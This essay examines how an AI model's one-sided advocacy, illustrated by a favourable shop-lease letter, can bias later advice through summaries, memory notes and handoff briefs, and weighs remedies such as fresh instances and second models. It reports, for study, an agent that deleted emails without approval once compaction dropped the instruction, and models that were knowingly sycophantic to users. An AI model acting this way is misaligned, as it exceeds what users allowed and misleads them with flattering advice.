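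The software often keeps the full conversation in storage, but the model no longer reads it. Summarising the history again for every question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that using Claude Fable 5 to condense a history of 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reprints the Codex prompt for a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The summary should cover progress, "key decisions made", the user's preferences and the next steps. A note before the summary tells the next model to "build on the work that has already been done".

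This makes sense for programming, where a model that has already chosen a method should not start again. But in the lease chat, a summariser could record "the lease is a good deal" as a key decision, even though the model only wrote a letter saying so. The next model would be told to build on that conclusion. In the Codex-style version that Yang and colleagues tested, the user's earlier instructions also stay in the context, which here would include the request for a favourable letter.

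*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default prompt in OpenCode, another coding agent, calls for important technical decisions "and why they were made". Such a prompt could preserve the letter's arguments along with its conclusion.

Ordinary compaction is therefore a way to continue a conversation but a poor way to reset one. OpenAI tells developers that compaction allows longer conversations without starting new chats. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* recommends compaction when a long history is still relevant, and a fresh start when the phase of work changes or when Codex keeps returning to an old assumption. Moving from advocacy to advice is a change of phase, so under this guidance it calls for a fresh start.

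Automatic compaction also happens before the user's next question. In the notation of Tirmazi and colleagues, the final answer is

answer = Int(Cond(X), q)

where X is the conversation, Cond is the summariser, q is the later question, and Int is the model that answers from the summary. Cond reads X but not q. If compaction happens just after the letter, the summariser sees a finished writing task and may have no sign that the owner will ask whether to sign. It then has little reason to keep the repairs clause.

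### Two summaries of the lease conversation

Suppose the letter includes the unsupported line about rising footfall. A summary written to continue the work might read:

> The user is taking a five-year lease on a corner shop unit. We established that the lease is a good deal because the rent is 15% below the market, the position is strong and footfall is rising. The letter to the partner is finished. The next step is to help the user complete the deal.

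A summary limited to sourced facts and open questions might read:

> The draft lease is for a corner unit, has a five-year term, and requires the tenant to pay for structural repairs. The user said that similar units on the street rent for about 15% more, but this is unchecked. The open questions are what condition the building is in, what structural repairs could cost, and whether the tenants of the similar units also pay for them.

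The table traces what each summary passes on.

| In the conversation | Summary that keeps the conclusion | Summary of facts and questions |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's rent comparison | A market fact, slightly wrong | The owner's unchecked figure |
| Corner position | A strength | A plain fact |
| Structural repairs clause | Missing | Present, with questions about its cost |
| The letter's footfall claim | An established fact | Missing |
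| The letter's conclusion | An established fact | Missing |
| The request for a letter in favour | A goal, to complete the deal | Missing |

The rent figure is wrong because a unit whose neighbours cost 15% more is only about 13% cheaper than they are (1 − 1/1.15 ≈ 0.13). A bigger problem is that the first summary doesn't show where its claims came from. The original chat showed that the footfall claim came from a letter the owner had asked the model to slant, but after compaction the claim looks like a finding. A summary like this could bias the advice more than the letter itself.

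After a letter against the lease, a summary that keeps the conclusion would call the lease a bad deal, whereas a summary of facts and questions should stay the same. If both conversations produce identical summaries, stance carryover is zero. But a summariser that has read the letter may select facts with the same slant. For example, it could leave out the repairs clause while including only true statements. It is safer to have the model summarise only the lease and the owner's factual messages.

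An experimenter could check for slant by showing the summaries to people who have not seen the letters and asking which side each letter took. If these readers are right only about half the time, the summaries reveal little about the assigned side.

A stricter prompt needs careful wording. One in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) forbids inferences and allows only information stated clearly in the conversation. The letter's conclusion is stated clearly, so it could still end up in the summary. The prompt also excludes anything uncertain, which would remove the open questions about repairs.

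The OpenClaw prompt reprinted in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it instructs the summariser to preserve who contributed each important fact, decision or disagreement. That rule covers different people writing to the same agent, but the owner needs a similar one to separate claims in the model's letter from facts in the lease.

### What summaries lose and change

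No published study appears to compare a model's advice before and after a summary replaces the conversation in which the model wrote advocacy. Related studies have measured answer quality, lost information and changes in tone.

Huang and colleagues compared full history with one-sentence summaries that each model wrote itself. With the summaries, replies were often as good or better, and the median reply was about 25% shorter. With full history, the models sometimes repeated their earlier replies instead of addressing the new message.

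Yang and colleagues also found gains on programming tasks in which a user reveals the requirements over several turns. Codex-style summaries raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.4% with Qwen3-Coder and from 26.4% to 36.8% with gpt-oss-20b.

Neither study measured stance. A one-sentence summary of the lease letter might identify it as advocacy ("I wrote a letter arguing that the lease is a good deal") or only repeat its claim ("The lease is a good deal because the rent is low").

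Heavy compression also loses facts. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude reduce 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to 3,000. Working from the summary, Claude answered 40% of questions about the facts correctly. For the other 60%, it replied that it didn't have the information.

A lease chat is much shorter and would need far less compression, so the 60% figure does not apply. The model's admissions were also responses to questions about specific facts. An owner who asks "who pays for structural repairs?" might learn that the summary doesn't cover it, but asking "should I sign it?" may produce no such warning, because nothing in the summary indicates that the clause exists.

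Instructions about how to work are especially easy to lose. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had set 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of the constraints overall, but the losses were uneven:

| Type of constraint | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) suggests that a summariser keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that a model can continue without knowing every rule. In the paper, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent complied at first, but after compaction removed the instruction, it deleted ten emails without approval.

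Repeated compaction makes this worse. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project constraints in a long conversation and found that 91% survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. "Remember that the letter was one-sided when you advise me" is also an instruction about how to work, so an owner who relies on it should repeat it after any compaction.

Summaries can change the tone of a text too. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The share of summaries with a different label from their source was

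φ = (number of changed labels) / (number of summaries)

Across the four models and two collections, φ averaged 21.86%, ranging from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, both on the same reviews.

Most of these changes were small. A summary switched between positive and negative in at most 4% of cases for any model and collection. By the paper's figures, about 63% of the changes were towards neutral, so these models toned a text down more often than they slanted it.

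Newer models did not do better. When a reviewer asked about other model families while the paper was under review as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the researchers reported label changes of 45.9% on news and 27.8% on reviews for Qwen3-4B, and 41.9% and 26.5% for Gemma 3 27B. Another reviewer objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, so giving each a single label may oversimplify the differences. Some of the changes could then come from labelling a mixed text one way and its summary another.

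Tone is also different from stance. The summary "The user should sign the lease" has a neutral tone but repeats the letter's whole conclusion. An accurate summary of an enthusiastic letter would keep its tone and could still identify it as advocacy. The 21.86% figure shows that summaries often change how a text presents its subject, but it can't be used to estimate carryover.

Summaries may also remove doubt. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos contained fewer hedges, such as "maybe", than the transcripts, because conversational hedges fell by more than formal ones rose. Wan and colleagues found that agents working from summaries answered more readily but less accurately. One cause of the failures they examined was that summaries turned ambiguous information into definite claims. A summary could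 likewise turn "the rent may be below the market" into "the rent is below the market".

### Why a new chat may not be fresh

If a chat product stores notes about its users, an owner could open a new window, paste in only the lease, and still get advice that reflects the old chat.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured how such notes affect a model's answers. They wrote conversations in which a user expresses a plausible but mistaken view about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a related question with no history, with the full conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory tools had extracted from it.

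The measure of sycophancy is the share of questions the model answered correctly with no history but then answered with the user's mistaken option. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Sycophancy, moral questions | Accuracy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.0% | 94.8% | 1.3% |
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
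| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 55.7% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 62.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 78.6% | 3.7% |

For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a few stored notes had a much stronger effect than the full conversation they came from. With notes from Mem0, GPT-5.2 did little better than chance on the moral questions, which had two options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

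Bensal and colleagues attribute much of this to the notes the tools extract, which tend to keep the user's claims and leave out the assistant's corrections. Mem0 stored an average of 1.3 notes per moral conversation, about 47 tokens in all. Its sycophancy rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's view and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism and admitted the mistake.

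The prompt's format also affected sycophancy. In a separate comparison, sycophancy on moral questions was 21.4% when the model received the original conversation in a format meant for memories, and 12.6% with a minimal prompt.

These users really held the mistaken view, so this is evidence about remembered opinions and only indirectly about advocacy. But a memory tool might record "help me show my partner what a great deal this is" as "The user thinks the lease is a great deal". A tool that stores mainly what users say would discard the letter's arguments and keep an opinion the owner may not hold. Writing "I haven't decided whether this is a good deal" in the original chat might help, since the tools did pick up users' retractions.

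Stored notes can affect a model's advice about the lease even if they don't mention it. *PersistBench* (2026) tests models on open-ended questions when their stored memories include the user's strong beliefs or claims of expertise. The questions don't ask for the user's view, but models often echo it. A note that the owner is an experienced property investor could make a model defer to the owner's apparent view of the lease.

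### Fixing the memory or turning it off

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. The first added a warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions and told the model to judge as a neutral observer. The second made Mem0 extract notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced the notes with a prose summary by GPT-5.2 that recorded who had said what. The researchers also tested recall from long conversations to check that the changes did not damage useful memory.

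| Version | Sycophancy, moral questions | Accuracy, recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning added | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary in place of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

With the full conversation, the comparable sycophancy rate was 6.1%. The summaries therefore removed about 81% of the excess that Mem0 had added:

(41.0 − 12.8) / (41.0 − 6.1) ≈ 0.81

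The warning, which resembles an instruction to reassess neutrally, helped least. Summary length made little difference in a separate test, so the gain probably came from including the assistant's side of the conversation.

That may not work for the lease. In the experiment, the assistant's side could include corrections to the user's mistake, but in the lease chat it includes the letter. A summary that accurately records what the assistant wrote would bring the advocacy into the new chat, unless it also makes clear that the owner asked for a one-sided letter. Bensal and colleagues also do not recommend replacing stored notes with summaries in real products, because their version had no way to reconcile old summaries with new information.

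An owner who wants a fresh context can avoid these problems by using a chat that reads no stored memories. Some products offer a temporary or incognito chat, but this mode must stop the app from reading old memories, not only from saving new ones. Custom instructions and shared project files can also carry the owner's view into a new chat, so the owner should check whether the mode excludes them.

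Asking the new chat what it remembers is a weak test. In the experiment by Bensal and colleagues, MemOS and Zep searched their stores for notes related to the question. A tool that works this way might return nothing for "what do you know about me?" and then retrieve notes about the owner's enthusiasm for the lease when the owner asks whether to sign it.

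## Asking a separate instance

A letter cannot sway an instance that never receives it. The shop owner can get such an instance by opening a chat that reads no stored memories, and software can get one by making a second call to the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the facts the owner supplied, including the lease itself.
2. Leave out the letter, the request for it and any remark that takes its side.
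3. Ask a question that doesn't favour one answer, such as "should the tenant sign, refuse or ask for changes?"
4. Send the facts and the question to an instance that has received nothing else.
5. Show the owner the answer without editing it.

The facts and the question make up the handoff brief. The original chat stays intact, so the owner can go back to it and revise the letter.

Skipping the first step tends to make answers worse. An instance that receives only "should I sign it?", for example, has no lease to assess. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the last message of a conversation with answers to the same message sent alone. The two differed materially in 44.7% of cases, and 26.7% of the differences involved a changed recommendation or conclusion. The answers with full context averaged 3.80 out of 4, and the others averaged 3.31.

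The fourth step can fail without the owner noticing. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent can pass a task to a subagent, which is a separate instance. An ordinary subagent starts fresh, but a fork inherits the whole conversation, which here would include the letter. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends an ordinary subagent for independent judgement and a fork for continuing the same reasoning. It also warns that Claude can start a fork on its own when fork mode is on.

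According to Anthropic, the main agent receives the subagent's report but may summarize it for the user, so a developer who wants the exact wording has to ask for it. In the lease chat, the main agent still has the letter in its context, so its summary could bias the advice again.

The owner can use the same model or a different one as the adviser, and can ask one adviser or several. The owner can also leave all argument out of the brief or include a case for each side.

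### A copy without the biasing information

When Christian and Mazor tested models on decisions about people and two-party disputes, instructions to ignore biasing details mostly failed. For the same decisions, they also gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the reply.

At first they let the models decide when to consult the copy. In the decisions about people, GPT-4.1 consulted it 3% of the time when it had no instruction about bias, and Qwen never did. Telling the models to ignore race and gender raised the rates to 24% for GPT-4.1 and 30% for Qwen. Telling them not to discriminate had almost no effect.

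The models' briefs were also flawed. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its briefs. Qwen left them in 78%. Some briefs described the case but omitted the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation. In the disputes, the models rarely consulted the copy and often told it too little when they did.

Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the briefs themselves. For the decisions, they removed race and gender. For the disputes, they kept both accounts in full but replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They then gave the copy's answer to the first model and measured the first model's final answer to the user.

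In the decisions about people, this brought both models closer to their uninformed answers than they were with no remedy. Every instruction alone had moved them further away. Neither model showed a significant bias for or against any group any longer.

GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 79% of the disputes, and Qwen did so in 85%. The tilt towards the user was much smaller than with instructions alone but still statistically significant, partly because the models followed the copy more often when it sided with the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not.

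Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The same percentages could arise without that knowledge, because the first model still had the user's label in its context and that label had biased its answers before. Either way, the remaining bias came from letting the first model give the final answer. If the user had read the copy's answer directly, the label could not have affected it.

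This is indirect evidence about the lease, since neither model had written an argument before it answered. It still supports having someone other than the first model write the brief, and sending the adviser's answer straight to the owner.

### A second review in a fresh session

Another test of separation did begin with text the model had written. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that were planted ones) and recall (the share of planted errors found):

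F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Review | What the reviewer could read | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text only | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | The whole conversation | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The text and the original request | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that this ranking held in only one of three runs, and excluded a same-session run with unverifiable records. In the corrected analysis, the fresh review clearly beat only one alternative, a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

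Even the surviving result has a confound, which Song acknowledges. The texts and the same-session reviews were in Korean, but the fresh-session reviews were in English. Claude may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions. But the scoring program compared each review with Korean descriptions of the errors, which would put the English reviews at a disadvantage. Song is therefore uncertain which way the language difference biases the result.

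The experiment also measures how well a reviewer finds errors, not whether its judgment is one-sided. A reviewer could confirm every statement in the lease letter and still give too little weight to the repairs clause, because a one-sided letter can be entirely true. Song's method is better suited to checking the letter for mistakes before it goes to the partner.

### How a one-sided brief sways a new instance

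A fresh instance depends heavily on its brief, which may be its only information about the case. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* shows that a few sentences can change a model's answer. The experiment used 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, such as whether the Great Schism was a good religious event. Each question came with three to seven arguments for one side, each a single plain sentence.

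Five models each answered every question 50 times, and the majority answer was taken as the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which that answer matched the side the arguments supported, before and after the model read the arguments as a paragraph.

| Model | Yes or no, before | Yes or no, after | Agree or disagree, before | Agree or disagree, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
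| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 43.3 | 3.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 | 40.0 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.3 | 43.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Most opinions that started out neutral or opposed stayed that way, but these are large gains for a few sentences. Adding more arguments did not reliably increase the effect. The arguments' content mattered, at least for GPT-OSS, whose gain on the yes-or-no questions fell from 46.7 points to 6.7 when the arguments came from a different topic of the same kind.

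The researcher checked that the arguments contained no false information and kept them free of rhetorical devices. An accurate but selective list of facts could therefore also bias a brief. For example, "The unit is on a corner, and similar units cost 15% more" is as plain as any sentence in the experiment, but it leaves out the repairs.

The prompt's wording may have added to the effect. In the paper's example of a yes-or-no prompt, the paragraph ends by stating that the Great Schism was a good religious event, and the prompt then asks whether it was. A brief that ends "so the lease looks like a good deal" would do the same. Changing the yes-or-no question to a statement followed by "Right?" made almost all the replies neutral, with or without the arguments.

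### Giving the adviser both sides

An owner who wants the adviser to consider arguments can include a case for each side. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with three instances of one model. One instance rated its agreement with a statement on a scale from −10 to 10. The other two then argued for and against the statement over four turns, and the first read the debate and gave a new rating.

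In a second version, the researchers told the debater defending the first instance's original side to argue badly. They also measured how much the rating changed when they only reworded the question. The table shows the average shifts, in points, for six of the models.

| Model | Reworded question | Both sides argue well | One side argues badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
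| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 3.1, small version | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| JAIS 13B | 0.09 | 5.56 | 4.78 |

A shift after a balanced debate may be justified, since the debate can raise a point the model had missed. The shifts in the last column are harder to defend. Mistral Large's rating of the same statement moved about two and a half times as far when the case for its original view was badly argued, so the rating depended partly on the debaters' skill. An owner who attaches a polished letter and a hasty reply could get advice that mostly reflects which was better written.

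The final prompt reminded the instance that gave the ratings of its first rating, so it was not entirely fresh the second time. This may have limited the shifts, because models in other experiments changed an answer less often when they could see it. The side in favour also speaks last in the prompts the paper prints, so the order of the speeches may have affected the results.

Two opposing arguments are still likely to be better than one. Rennard and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which models judged stronger models' arguments about a text. The judges were 76% accurate after a debate, significantly more accurate than when only one model presented an argument.

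### Three briefs for the lease

Suppose the owner is choosing between three briefs that all contain the full lease and the rent comparison. The first adds the letter the model has just written, the second adds a letter for each side, and the third adds nothing. The scores below are invented and continue the earlier example, in which the favourable letter led to a score of 5.2 in the original chat and the hostile letter led to 3.4.

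| Brief | A(pro) | A(con) | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and the letter just written | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| Facts and both letters | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts only | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

With the first brief, the separate instance still reads the one-sided letter. It doesn't see the owner's request for the letter or the label marking the letter as its own work, so its advice might tilt a little less. But the letter's reasons could still sway it. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved toward an essay's position even when the user had supplied the essay.

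The second brief eliminates stance carryover because the adviser reads the same two letters whichever one the owner asked for first. The score can still be wrong, and here it is 4.4 because the hostile letter happens to be better written. The owner can reduce this problem by asking for two letters of equal length in the same style, then running the brief twice with the letters in opposite orders.

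The facts-only brief is the safest starting point. It could read:

> The full draft of a five-year lease for a corner shop unit is attached. The tenant says similar units on the street rent for about 15% more, but has not checked whether their terms are comparable. Should the tenant sign, refuse or ask for changes? List the terms that matter most and what each could cost, note any missing information, and then recommend one option.

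Attaching the whole lease prevents the writer of the brief from leaving out the repairs clause. The brief omits the partner's doubts and the owner's wish to overcome them. Unlike the copy in the disputes, this adviser knows which party it is advising. It needs to know this because a clause that costs the tenant money may save the landlord money.

Adding both letters makes sense if the facts-only answer seems thin. The letters may raise points that aren't apparent from the lease, such as how the partner would react to an unexpected repair bill. The owner could instead add those points to the brief as questions, which would avoid most of the rhetoric.

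### Who should write the brief

The facts-only brief removes all carryover only if it would be the same whichever letter the model had written. The owner can ensure this by copying in the lease and the rent figure. If the owner instead asks the advocacy chat to "write a summary for another AI", the model may choose facts that suit its letter.

Model-written briefs can go wrong even when there is no letter. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on factual questions that required web searches. In one arrangement, the model searched for itself. In another, it had to send each question to a fresh copy of itself, which searched and returned only a final answer.

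Models averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before their training data ended, whether they searched directly or had to delegate. On newer facts, accuracy was 75% with direct search and 66% with delegation. On recent economic growth figures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate.

One cause was that the models added their own assumptions to the brief, and these were often wrong about newer facts. For instance, a model that needed the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club* told its copy to look for a film. A model can't know the lease's terms from training either, so its brief might describe the usual terms of a lease instead of the terms of this one.

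The models also overruled correct answers. In one case, the copy gave 2016 as a book's publication year, and the first model decided from memory that it was 2022 and wrote "Subagent is wrong." A model that has just argued for a lease might dismiss a copy's recommendation against it in the same way.

These errors came from mistaken assumptions about facts, so they don't show that a model would slant a brief in favour of its letter. They are still a good reason to copy the source material word for word, or at least to read the brief before sending it.

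### What two instances of one model share

A separate instance doesn't see the earlier conversation, but it has the same weights. It therefore has the same default lean as the instance that wrote the letter, and polling several copies can't correct that lean.

Shared weights might also lead the adviser to favour text by its own model. That matters only if the brief contains such text, as it does when the owner attaches a letter. The bias is hard to measure, because a model may rate its own answers highly for the good reason that they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which deals with medical answers, avoids this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

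D = (average rank from outside judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive D means the model places its own answer higher than outside judges do.

Much of the self-preference in earlier research may have been a measurement error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies with a new control that replaced the judge's own wrong answer with one from another model. Judges that are unsure can pick a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it, and this uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In half of the experiments that had reported the bias, it was no longer statistically significant.

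Other recent results suggest that a smaller bias remains in some models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares AI judges with human ones, found that most judges favoured text from their own model or a related one. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, Google's judge showed most of the bias, which was negligible or not significant in the judges from Anthropic and OpenAI. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own model family.

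A general preference for AI-written text may matter more than a model's preference for its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same item. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

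If a brief includes the AI's letter in favour of the lease and the partner's emailed objections, an adviser might prefer the letter for its style. Switching to another company's model might not help, but putting both cases in the same style should reduce the problem. Żatuchin cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting two answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half.

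### Using a different model

A different model may find things that the first one misses. Song (2026) had models from other companies review the same 30 texts in *When Does a Second Model Help?* OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6, but the difference was not significant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reached 24.0%. Changing to a weaker model could therefore make the advice worse.

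The type of text seemed to matter. On the tutorials, every arrangement with a different model scored higher than every arrangement with the same model, while on code a fresh Opus session did best. Song did not test these differences between types of text for significance. A lease is closer to a tutorial than to code, but still very different from one.

Song also measured how far two reviews overlap, using the Jaccard index:

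J = (findings in both reviews) / (findings in either review)

Two fresh Opus sessions shared 52.2% of their findings on average. Opus and GPT-5.4 shared 46.1%, and Opus and Gemini Flash shared 36.5%. A different model finds partly different errors, but two sessions of the same model already differ a good deal.

One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models.

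Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models.

For an expensive decision like a five-year lease, the owner could send the same facts-only brief to two strong models from different companies, without showing either model the other's answer. Song describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers who could see previous conclusions confirmed them. If the models disagree about the repairs clause, the owner has a specific question for a surveyor or a solicitor. If they agree, the owner should still give that less weight than agreement between two independent advisers.

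## What separation costs the user

The shop owner can ask "should I sign it?" in the same chat with no preparation. Getting an answer from a fresh context takes more work, and the owner has to do most of it.

### Carrying the facts across

Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, asked eight people who use language models heavily at work how they manage their chats. Seven had struggled to try an alternative approach without losing their context or cluttering the conversation. One said copying everything into a new chat was "like a five-minute tax" on each alternative. Another kept 15 to 20 ChatGPT tabs open, and a third typed "BRANCH:" into the chat to mark where a new idea began.

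Attaching the lease to a new chat takes seconds, so separating the two tasks might take the owner less than five minutes. Remembering what else the first chat contained is harder. Suppose the owner mentioned in passing, several messages before the letter, that the partner plans to retire in two years. That matters a great deal for a five-year lease, but a brief with only the lease and the rent comparison would omit it. Natangelo gives a similar hypothetical, in which a user mentions a food allergy and the assistant ignores it when planning meals four sessions later.

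Losing a constraint is worse than having to retype details, because the owner may never notice the loss. There are studies of what model-written summaries lose, but apparently none of how many such details people leave out when they write a brief themselves. An application could help by listing the facts from the owner's messages and letting the owner correct the list before it goes to the adviser.

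Branching spares the user most of the copying. In CanvasConvo, a chat interface built by Amin and colleagues, a user can start a branch from any message, and the branch includes the conversation up to that point. A branch from just before the request for the letter would keep the lease and the partner's retirement plans, but lose anything the owner first mentioned in the request itself, such as the rent figure in the original example. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) found that branching cut the size of the context by 58.1% in 30 programming scenarios, with slightly better answers.

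Branches can also confuse users. When 24 people used CanvasConvo for five days, one difficulty was understanding which context a branch had kept. An owner who gets this wrong might believe the adviser has not read the letter when it has.

### The price of the tenth turn

Model providers charge developers by the token, which is about 0.75 English words according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. They charge much less for cached text, meaning text they recently processed at the start of an earlier request. The new request has to match the earlier one from the beginning, so if a developer changes one part, the provider has to process everything after it again.

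Suppose the owner's chat has ten turns and the tenth is "should I sign it?" The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- The system prompt has 600 tokens and the lease has 8,000. The application sends them first.
- Each of the owner's messages adds 100 tokens, including any reminder, and each reply has 500.
- A fresh context needs another 100 tokens for the owner's facts.
- The owner sends each message within five minutes of the last, and the model does no separate reasoning before it replies.
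- The model is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends as the starting point for most everyday work.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. With caching on, new input costs $5 per million and cached input costs $0.20.

By the tenth question, the context has grown to 14,100 tokens. If the owner adds a reminder to be neutral, 13,500 of them come from the cache. Only the ninth reply and the new message, 600 tokens in all, are new:

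cost = (13,500 × $0.20 + 600 × $5 + 500 × $20) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.016

The table gives the same calculation for four designs, in US cents.

| Design | Input tokens, turn 10 | Cached tokens, turn 10 | Turn 10, caching off | Turn 10, caching on | All ten turns, caching on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 14,100 | 13,500 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| Role switch | 14,100 | 0 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 25.5 |
| Cleared context | 8,800 | 8,600 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 18.8 |
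| Separate instance with a brief | 8,800 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 22.9 |

The role switch costs the most because the system prompt comes first, so replacing it means the whole conversation is processed as new input. An operator can avoid this by adding the new role as a later message, which would cost about as much as a reminder. Anthropic's *prompt caching* page for Claude Code describes this approach for plan mode, whose instructions go at the end of the conversation and leave the cache intact.

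The cleared context is cheapest only if it starts with the same system prompt and lease, and the application has marked the end of the lease as a caching point. The separate instance has its own system prompt, so it can't reuse the cached text. A different model can't either, since each model has its own cache.

The savings also depend on how soon the owner sends the next request. By default, Anthropic's cache expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If the owner spends ten minutes reading the letter, the reminder costs 8.1 cents too, and both designs with shorter contexts cost 5.4 cents.

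The gap is similar at a second provider. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $10 per million tokens for writing to the cache, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. At the same token counts, the tenth turn would cost 3.1 cents with a reminder and 16.1 cents with a new system prompt.

For one owner, these differences are trivial. The cheapest and most expensive designs on Opus 5.5 differ by less than seven cents, while five minutes of copying costs $1.67 to someone who values their time at $20 an hour. For a company that handles a million such requests, using a separate instance instead of a reminder adds about $38,000, which may be a reason to reserve separate instances for expensive decisions.

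### Waiting for a second call

A request that misses the cache is slower and more expensive. No published study appears to compare how long these four designs take, so the rest is inference.

A separate instance doesn't have to make the owner wait longer. The adviser doesn't need the letter, so the application can send it the facts while the first instance is still writing. The advice could then be ready before the owner requests it. However, the company pays for the call even if the owner never asks for the advice.

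The wait is longest when the first model manages the handoff. It has to write a brief, wait for the adviser's answer and then report it, so the owner waits for three replies in a row instead of one.

### Advice that contradicts the letter

When the separation works, the owner may get a letter that praises the lease and, a minute later, advice from the same product not to sign it. This is useful if the owner remembers that they asked for a one-sided letter. The advice shows which objections the partner may raise and gives the owner a chance to reconsider before sending the letter.

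The two texts can also differ only in emphasis, as when the letter stresses the low rent and the advice stresses the repairs clause. A conflict over facts is more serious. If the letter says footfall is rising but the advice notes that nobody has supplied footfall figures, the owner should check the claim or cut it from the letter.

The rubric in *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulated conversations with chatbots, counts a chatbot's self-contradiction as a source of user confusion only if it cannot reasonably be explained as exploring several perspectives. The rubric is a rule for labelling conversations and does not measure how people react.

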